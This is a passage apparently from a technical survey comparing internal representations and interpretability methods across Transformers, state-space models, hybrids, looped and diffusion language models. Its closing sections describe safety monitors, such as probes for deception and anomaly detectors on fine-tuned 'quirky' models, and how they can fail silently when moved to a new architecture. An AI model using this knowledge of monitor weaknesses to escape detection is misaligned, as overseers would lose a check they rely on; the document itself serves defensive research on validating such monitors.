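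Such a difference can make CKA misleading, as in the last row of the example. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares a Pythia model with RWKV, a recurrent language model based on linear attention. Both have 32 layers and the same width. Linear CKA averaged only 0.05 between layers with the same number and 0.03 between other layers. Yet on held-out text, affine maps fitted at five layers predicted 49% of the variance in Pythia's vectors from RWKV's, and 54% in the other direction. Kotama and colleagues rescaled every dimension to the same variance before fitting the maps but not before calculating CKA, so a few large dimensions may explain much of the contrast.

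The dominant direction in Transformers also doesn't seem to hold more of the information that probes are trained to find than the one in state-space models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to identify the object of a factual statement, such as a person's occupation. Removing the largest principal components lowered probe accuracy by similar amounts in both architectures, and probes restricted to the same small number of dimensions also performed similarly. Compressing one token's vector with an autoencoder changed the two models' predictions by similar amounts at every layer except the last, where the state-space model's predictions changed much more.

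*A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the tokens within a text are to one another in five models. It used the cosine similarity between token vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the Transformers GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, the similarity was about 0.9 and 0.7 respectively through most layers, then fell to about 0.3 near the end. In the state-space model Mamba-2.8B, it stayed near 0.1 until about layer 40 of 64, then climbed to 0.7. In Mamba2-2.7B it stayed low throughout, so the late rise does not occur in all state-space models.

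Hoang and colleagues describe the Transformers' tokens as losing their distinctness early and recovering it late. But cosine similarity also rises if a network adds the same large vector to every token, which removes no information that a linear probe could use. Their probe results support this explanation. In both Transformers, probes for the relevant document or key were most accurate around layer 10 of 32, where the tokens' cosine similarity was still very high. Such a shared vector would not affect CKA, which subtracts the average vector first.

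The random-weight controls suggest that token similarity comes from architecture in Transformers and from training in Mamba models. Token similarity in GPT-Neo was 0.75 to 1 with or without training, but in an untrained Mamba2 it stayed between 0 and 0.25. Other properties did not differ consistently between the two families. Vectors changed more smoothly from layer to layer in Mamba-2.8B than in either Transformer, but less smoothly in Mamba2-2.7B.

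### Single topics and nearby tokens

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the representations of Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B were more similar on narrower sets of inputs. On general text, CKA between the two models averaged 0.52, taking the best-matching layer each time. On sentences that express a single type of fact, such as which continent a place is in, it averaged 0.78. This gap remained after whitening. They conclude that the two architectures organize individual concepts in similar ways even though their overall geometry differs.

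Some of this gap may come from the number of inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA between two unrelated networks is above zero and grows with the ratio of network width to sample size. With few inputs, every pair of dimensions is slightly correlated by accident, and CKA adds up the squares of all these correlations. If all d dimensions vary equally, the expected score on n inputs is roughly

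d/(d + n).

Both models have 2,048 dimensions, so unrelated networks would have a CKA score of about 0.17 on the 10,000 tokens of general text that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used, and about 0.67 on 1,000 facts of one type. Real activations vary less evenly, which lowers both figures, but the smaller sample still has the higher baseline. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz obtained nearly the same scores with new samples, but this doesn't rule out inflation, which would be the same for samples of equal size. Shuffling the sentences in one model and recalculating CKA would show how much of the 0.78 is due to chance.

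Their result for nearest neighbours is more secure. With ten neighbours among 10,000 tokens, unrelated networks would share about 0.1% of them. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report high overlap between the two architectures at corresponding depths, and they found the same pattern in Falcon and FalconMamba. They describe the measure as unaffected by linear transformations. This is too strong, because stretching one direction can change which tokens are closest. The measure is therefore sensitive to differences in the shape of the models' activations, and the trained models agree on neighbours despite those differences.

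This agreement appears early in training. After 5,000 steps, about 4% of its training, Pythia was as similar to the finished Mamba as to its own final version, by both CKA and neighbour overlap. The dominance of its largest direction settled later, at about 25%. A language model still has much to learn after 4% of its training, so CKA and neighbour overlap probably reflect mostly simple regularities, such as which words occur in similar contexts.

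### Matching individual features

*Towards Universality* was the first large comparison of features across the two architectures. It trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, recorded the features' activity on a million tokens, and matched each Pythia feature to the most strongly correlated feature in any layer of Mamba. To separate the effect of architecture from other sources of variation, it repeated the search on a Pythia trained from another seed and on new autoencoders for the original Pythia. The table gives the averages from the paper's final version, from 2025.

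| Pythia-160M's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random features | below 0.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Pythia-160M from another seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia with new autoencoders | 0.806 |

Changing the seed lowers the average by 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only a further 0.044. The true effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so there are more candidates for each match. Still, most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba would also exist between two Pythia models trained from different seeds.

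The features that match best, with correlations close to 1, are mostly simple and usually respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually score between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples. For the same reason, the researchers could not identify any feature as unique to one architecture.

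They did find a difference in how the models perform induction. Like most of Arora and colleagues' small Mambas, Mamba-130M joins a key to its value one position late, at the token after the value. Transformers don't have this delay. The researchers call the delay the "off-by-one" motif and don't know why it develops. It would be easy to miss in the comparisons above, which all use the residual stream and not the memory.

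### How demanding a 99.98% match is

A study from September 2026 reports much stronger agreement. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, matched 12,288 features from the middle of Mamba-130M with 32,768 from the middle of Pythia-70M, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a feature as active whenever its value was above zero, and measured overlap with the Jaccard index:

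J = (tokens where both features are active)/(tokens where at least one is active).

They call a feature aligned if its best match has J above 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba's features met this standard.

The threshold of J = 0.35 is a low standard for a match. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a J of 0.35 means both are active on about 520 of the same tokens. The highest J for any feature was 0.412, or about 580 shared tokens, so none of the 12,288 features has a close counterpart by this measure. Nagaraj and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.412, and a threshold of 0.45 would have given a match rate of zero.

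Even a J of 0.35 could arise by chance if the features are active often enough. If a Mamba feature is active on 40% of tokens and some Pythia feature is active on all of them, their J is 0.40 even if they have nothing in common. Two unrelated features that are each active on only 1% of tokens would have a J of about 0.005. All but three of the best matches fell between 0.35 and 0.412, which is a strangely narrow range for features with different meanings. In *Towards Universality*, by contrast, more than a quarter of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with one in Mamba, while others had no good match. One possible explanation for the narrow range is that the new Mamba autoencoder produced features that are active on a large share of tokens.

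Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline from random pairs of features and that the larger Pythia dictionary may inflate the 99.98% match rate. Without that baseline, the match rate adds little to the earlier evidence that the two architectures share many features.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, called the platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. Their evidence included increasing similarity between the representations of separately trained language and vision models.

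Gröger and colleagues argue that part of this increase comes from the size of the models. More capable models tend to be wider, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also tend to have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so having more layers also raises the score expected by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model many times and recalculate the final score, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score for a measure with a maximum of 1 is

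(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. This has the same form as chance-normalized accuracy for probes.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the pairs agreed more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which only neighbourhoods converge. All the language models were Transformers, so the test provides no direct evidence about state-space models.

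Later work has narrowed the original claim further. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, confirmed the trend for newer models, provided the image captions are clean and informative. But language and vision models remained much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the hypothesis is that models agree on the whole representation, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, a much weaker criterion.

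Another recent result seems to contradict the Aristotelian view. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models, none of them a state-space model. They ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 over pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 0.5% to the other. By this measure, the models arrange sentences similarly overall but differ in the details.

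The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Neighbour overlap tests whether items have the same neighbours in two models, while Wu and Khosla's method tests whether the distances between items are in the same order. Gröger and colleagues also found no agreement on short distances. Their main result concerns how agreement changes with capability, whereas Wu and Khosla measured the level of agreement at one time. Some of the drop to 0.10 may also come from how Wu and Khosla selected pairs. They kept any pair that was close in either model, including pairs that were distant in the other, which lowers the correlation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a similar point about the earlier debate, in which the "local" and "global" measures differed in what they compared as well as in scale.

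The measured similarity also depends on the choice of inputs. Restricting the inputs to one type of fact raised the similarity between Pythia and Mamba. In Wu and Khosla's experiments, the correlation was 0.48 for a varied set of sentences, 0.50 for paraphrases, and 0.33 for sentences with the same syntax but different content. In *Dogs aren’t Cars*, restricting the images to dog breeds revealed disagreements between architectures that a wider range of images had hidden. On a test set with many obvious categories, any two networks that separate those categories can get a high similarity score.

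### Whether similar layers come at the same depth

A similarity measure can also compare layers by depth, which is closer to what layer profiles show. In *Towards Universality*, a feature in layer l of Pythia, which has 12 layers, most often had its best match around layer 2l of Mamba, which has 24. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz likewise found high neighbour overlap at the same relative depth. Both results suggest the two architectures process ordinary text in roughly the same order.

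The layers of RWKV and Pythia did not line up in this way. By CKA, only 2 of 32 RWKV layers were most similar to the Pythia layer with the same number. Linear maps between layers with the same number explained 87% of the variance on the data used to fit them, and maps between layers with different numbers explained 84%. The maps have so many parameters that these high values mean little, but the small difference between them suggests that no particular pairing of layers stands out.

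The stage of processing also affects the similarity score. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.875 between language models before they settle on an answer and 0.274 afterwards. An average over all layers would hide this difference.

A particular quantity can also become readable at different depths in two networks whose layers match in depth overall. In Hoang and colleagues' retrieval tasks, probe accuracy peaked about a third of the way through both Transformers, within the first quarter of Mamba2-2.7B, and about 44% of the way through Mamba-2.8B or later. The two state-space models therefore differed more from each other than either did from the Transformers. In Jiang's experiments, bracket depth in Python code also approached its best readability at a smaller fraction of the model's depth in Pythia than in Mamba. A single quantity like this accounts for little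 of the variance in a layer, so CKA would barely change if only one network had it, just as (3a, b) and (3a, c) score 0.99.

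## Attempts to carry methods and findings to another architecture

A researcher who has studied a Transformer and turns to a state-space model might hope to reuse a method, such as training a linear probe on each layer; a qualitative finding, such as that models recall facts in their middle layers; or a more specific, quantitative finding, such as that the state is readable at layer 7. Even if the method works on both models, the findings may not carry over, because the probes' accuracy can peak at different layers in each.

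*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes whether methods transfer from whether conclusions do. It points out that most research has covered only convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models.

### Steering, lenses and probes for the truth

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three Transformer interpretability methods on Mamba and RWKV. They presented the work at AAAI as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025).

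The first method, steering, changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its residual stream. Paulo and colleagues used two-choice questions about seven behaviors, such as whether the model agrees to let people modify it. At each layer, the steering vector is

v = (average activation with the answer that shows the behavior) − (average activation with the other answer).

To steer a model, they added v to its residual stream as it ran, usually multiplied by a number between −3 and 3. Steering worked best in the middle layers of every model. The closest comparison is between Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a Transformer pretrained on the same dataset. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had almost no effect on some behaviors, such as sycophancy. These maximums come from different behaviors, so they are weak evidence that Mamba is harder to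 steer. Among the larger models, RWKV responded to steering less strongly than Llama 2 but more consistently.

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because their memory compresses the whole context into one place, so they calculated a second vector from the memory in the same way. Steering the memory worked too, but using both vectors had only slightly more effect than using one, which may be because steering the residual stream already changes the memory.

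Steering the memory has the advantage that a single change can last. For example, Paulo and colleagues subtracted RWKV's memory after an instruction to write in English from its memory after an instruction to use French. They added half of this difference once, just before the reply, and RWKV wrote its story about dogs in French. They gave such stories as examples and did not measure how often the method works.

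The logit lens reads a prediction from an intermediate layer by applying the model's final normalization and output layer directly to the residual stream. The tuned lens first applies an affine map, trained for each layer to bring the result close to the model's final prediction. In Mamba and RWKV, as in Transformers, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

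The logit lens did much worse in Mamba's early layers than in those of the other models. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. Early in the network, the residual stream still resembles the input vector, so the lens returns the input token instead of a prediction. A Transformer can share this matrix too, so the difference doesn't come from recurrence.

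The third method, probing "quirky" models, is the closest to a safety monitor. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They trained probes on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the probes could still identify the correct answer on hard Bob questions. They also built an anomaly detector that compares the probe outputs from all layers with those on easy Alice questions, and tested whether it could tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

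| Type of probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

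The probes did slightly better on Mamba and the anomaly detector slightly better on BTLM. Paulo and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so their result shows that the procedure for building a monitor can transfer. They didn't test whether a monitor trained on one model works on another.

### Factual recall in Mamba

Earlier work on GPT models found that they complete a factual statement in two stages. In the early and middle layers, MLPs at the last token of the subject's name retrieve information about the subject. In later layers, attention moves the answer to the last token of the prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) looked for the same stages in Mamba-2.8B, which has neither MLPs nor attention.

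They used activation patching on 400 facts. For example, they replaced the subject in "Michael Jordan professionally played" with Pelé, then restored one of the original vectors to see whether the answer returned to basketball. Restoring a vector had strong effects at the same two places as in GPT models. Part of this pattern is unavoidable. The two prompts differ only in the subject, so restoring any other token's vector before the first layer changes nothing, and restoring the last token's vector after the final layer always brings back the answer. But the method does not force information about the subject to collect at the subject's last token by the middle layers.

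Mamba's components matched a Transformer's less well. The output of Mamba's state-space memory had strong effects only at the later stage, as attention does in a Transformer. No Mamba component matched a Transformer's MLPs, which have strong effects only at the earlier stage. The output projection, the matrix through which a Mamba layer writes to the residual stream, had the largest role in both stages.

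This made it harder to predict where to edit a fact. Rank-one editing changes a weight matrix so that it returns a new value for one subject, making the model say, for example, that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England. In Transformers, researchers edit an MLP matrix. Mamba's gate seemed the closest equivalent based on the patching results, but edits to the gate failed at some middle layers. Edits to the output projection worked best, but less well after about layer 43 of 64.

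Sharma and colleagues also tested whether an affine map could replace the model's calculation from the subject's vector to the answer. The map gave the right answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia-2.8B.

Attention knockout transferred only partly from Transformers to Mamba. In a Transformer, a researcher can stop one token from attending to another and leave everything else unchanged. Mamba's convolution and the nonlinearity after it make it hard to isolate a single connection between tokens. Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's information from all later tokens at once, so they couldn't test the special role of the prompt's last token.

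They speculate that the shared pattern comes from reading text in order, because the end of a name is where a model can first recognize the whole name. If so, other models that read in order should also collect information there, though perhaps in different layers and components.

### Identifying the indirect object

In the indirect object identification task, a model reads "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave a coin to" and should predict "Tom". Researchers have studied this task in detail in GPT-2 small. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the model's "name mover" heads attend to the earlier names and copy the right one to the end. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, suppress the wrong name, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

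Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a harder version of the task, with three names, in the 48-layer Mamba-370M. Layer 39, counting from 0, was a bottleneck. They searched for small sets of layers that could do the task when no other layer could move relevant information between tokens, and every set included layers 39 and 15. Like GPT-2's name movers, layer 39 wrote the useful information to the last position.

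To change which name the model predicted, they subtracted a name's average vector from the input to layer 39's memory and added another name's average. This worked more than 95% of the time. They had to make the change one token after the name because the layer's convolution had moved the information about the name forward one position. A probe or edit at the name's own position, the natural choice in a Transformer, would have missed that information.

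The average vectors for the first three names in the prompt were interchangeable with one another, but much less so with those for the names in the second sentence, which are repeats. Some earlier layer must therefore distinguish a name's second mention from its first. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out how, so it isn't known whether Mamba has an equivalent of the S-inhibition heads.

### Hybrids divide the work

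Findings about Mamba may not hold even for the Mamba layers of a hybrid model. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that removing attention from the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba reduced their in-context retrieval accuracy to 0%. Keeping only 15% of the attention heads preserved near-perfect retrieval and 84% of performance on MMLU.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) separated the two kinds of memory in Qwen3.5-4B, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, and Falcon-H1-3B, which combines it with Mamba. After each model had processed a context, the experiment kept either attention's record of earlier tokens or the recurrent memory and discarded the other. With only the recurrent memory, exact retrieval fell to zero, although models built entirely from recurrent layers can retrieve some information. Without the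 recurrent memory, the models no longer kept to the language, persona and tone set by the context. This fits the earlier result with RWKV, where changing the memory switched the reply to French.

The recurrent layers in hybrids also contribute to retrieval, however. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that these linear-attention layers carry the target of the search in their memory and help build the query that attention uses to find it. Removing attention would still stop retrieval completely in such a model.

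### Looped Transformers and diffusion models

A looped Transformer runs the same block of layers several times. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared one with an ordinary Transformer on a task whose intermediate steps are known. The input lists the links of a 16-node cycle in random order, and the network must follow them for a given number of steps. The looped network ran a four-layer block eight times, so both networks applied 32 layers. A node counted as readable when a probe's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points above that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The table shows where the nodes became readable on four-step questions.

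| Network | Learning rate | Runs that solved the task | Where nodes became readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | One after another, with the answer by layer 16 in one run |
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 0 of 5 | At most the first node, at layer 27 or later |
| Ordinary | 0.0003 | 4 of 5 | Almost all from layer 25 onward |
| Ordinary, also trained to predict at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 0.001 | 2 of 5 | One after another in uneven steps, from layer 10 or 16 |

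The nodes also became readable one after another in the looped network when it was trained at the lower learning rate, so the learning rate doesn't explain the contrast. Sharing weights may not be the only cause, because the networks had different starting weights and only the looped one received a signal marking each loop. Still, two Transformers with the same total depth solved the same task with very different layer profiles, and extra training targets changed the ordinary network's profile.

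The looped network used the states that the probes found. When Sesodia and colleagues replaced its activations on one question with those from a question with a different starting node, it finished the second question's path. In two of three runs, this always worked when they made the swap after the second loop or later. The number of steps per loop varied, though. On eight-step questions, most networks with 16 loops took about one step per loop, while those with four loops took several.

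Methods for reading a looped model can also give contradictory results. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied arithmetic in Huginn-3.5B, which repeats four blocks before passing the result through two final ones. They compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which runs the activations through the two final blocks before decoding them. After the fourth repeated block, nearly all of the coda lens's top tokens were numbers, but almost none of the logit lens's were. After the first block, the pattern reversed. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block's output has a different format because it must feed both the next loop and the final blocks. They conclude that researchers must check a lens separately at each layer.

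Diffusion language models need larger changes to the methods. Many interpretability experiments measure behavior by the next token, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that diffusion models fill in several positions at a time over repeated steps. A layer profile would also have to specify the step. Early work covers induction (*Induction in Both Directions*, 2026) and sparse autoencoders (*DLM-Scope*, 2026). Factual recall would be another useful test. If information about a subject collects at the end of its name because models process text in order, the effect should weaken in a model that can use context from both directions.

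### Moving a monitor to a new model

A probe used to detect deception at one layer of a model may still run without an error message after a developer replaces the model. For example, Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B both have 2,048 numbers in their residual streams, so a probe trained on one would run on the other, but its output would probably be meaningless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that interpretability tools can fail silently in this way. It recommends checking them continuously on live data and combining them with safeguards based on the model's behavior.

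Differences between Transformers can also make these methods harder to apply. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small MLPs. The survey explains that patching one activation can change which experts the later layers choose, which makes it hard to isolate that activation's own effect. It concludes that several methods have transferred beyond Transformers with varying success.

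To see what a new model requires, suppose that a state is readable at layer 7 of a 12-layer Transformer, and the next model is a 24-layer state-space model. Doubling the layer number gives layer 14. But Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M have these same depths, and in Jiang's tests on Python brackets, Pythia came close to its best accuracy at layer 6 and Mamba at layer 19. Before naming a layer in the new model, a researcher would need to:

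1. Check that the new model can do the task, and compare it with the old one at similar accuracy.
2. Settle the layer numbering. Layer 7 comes after seven blocks if the count starts at 1 and after eight if it starts at 0, so the same relative depth in the new model is after 14 or 16 blocks.
3. Choose what to probe. The state may be in the memory and not in the residual stream, or one token later than in the Transformer.
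4. Train new probes at all 24 layers, with shuffled-label controls and the same definition of "readable" as before.
5. Repeat the measurement on several training runs, or at least several fine-tuning runs if there is only one pretrained model.
6. Intervene on the state to test whether the model uses it, editing the same vector that the probe reads and fitting a new probe after any deletion.
7. For a monitor, measure missed cases and false alarms on the kind of inputs the model will receive in use.

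If the state is readable at layer 19, the developer can move the monitor there and validate it. If no layer works, the developer can't treat a lack of alerts as evidence that the model is safe.
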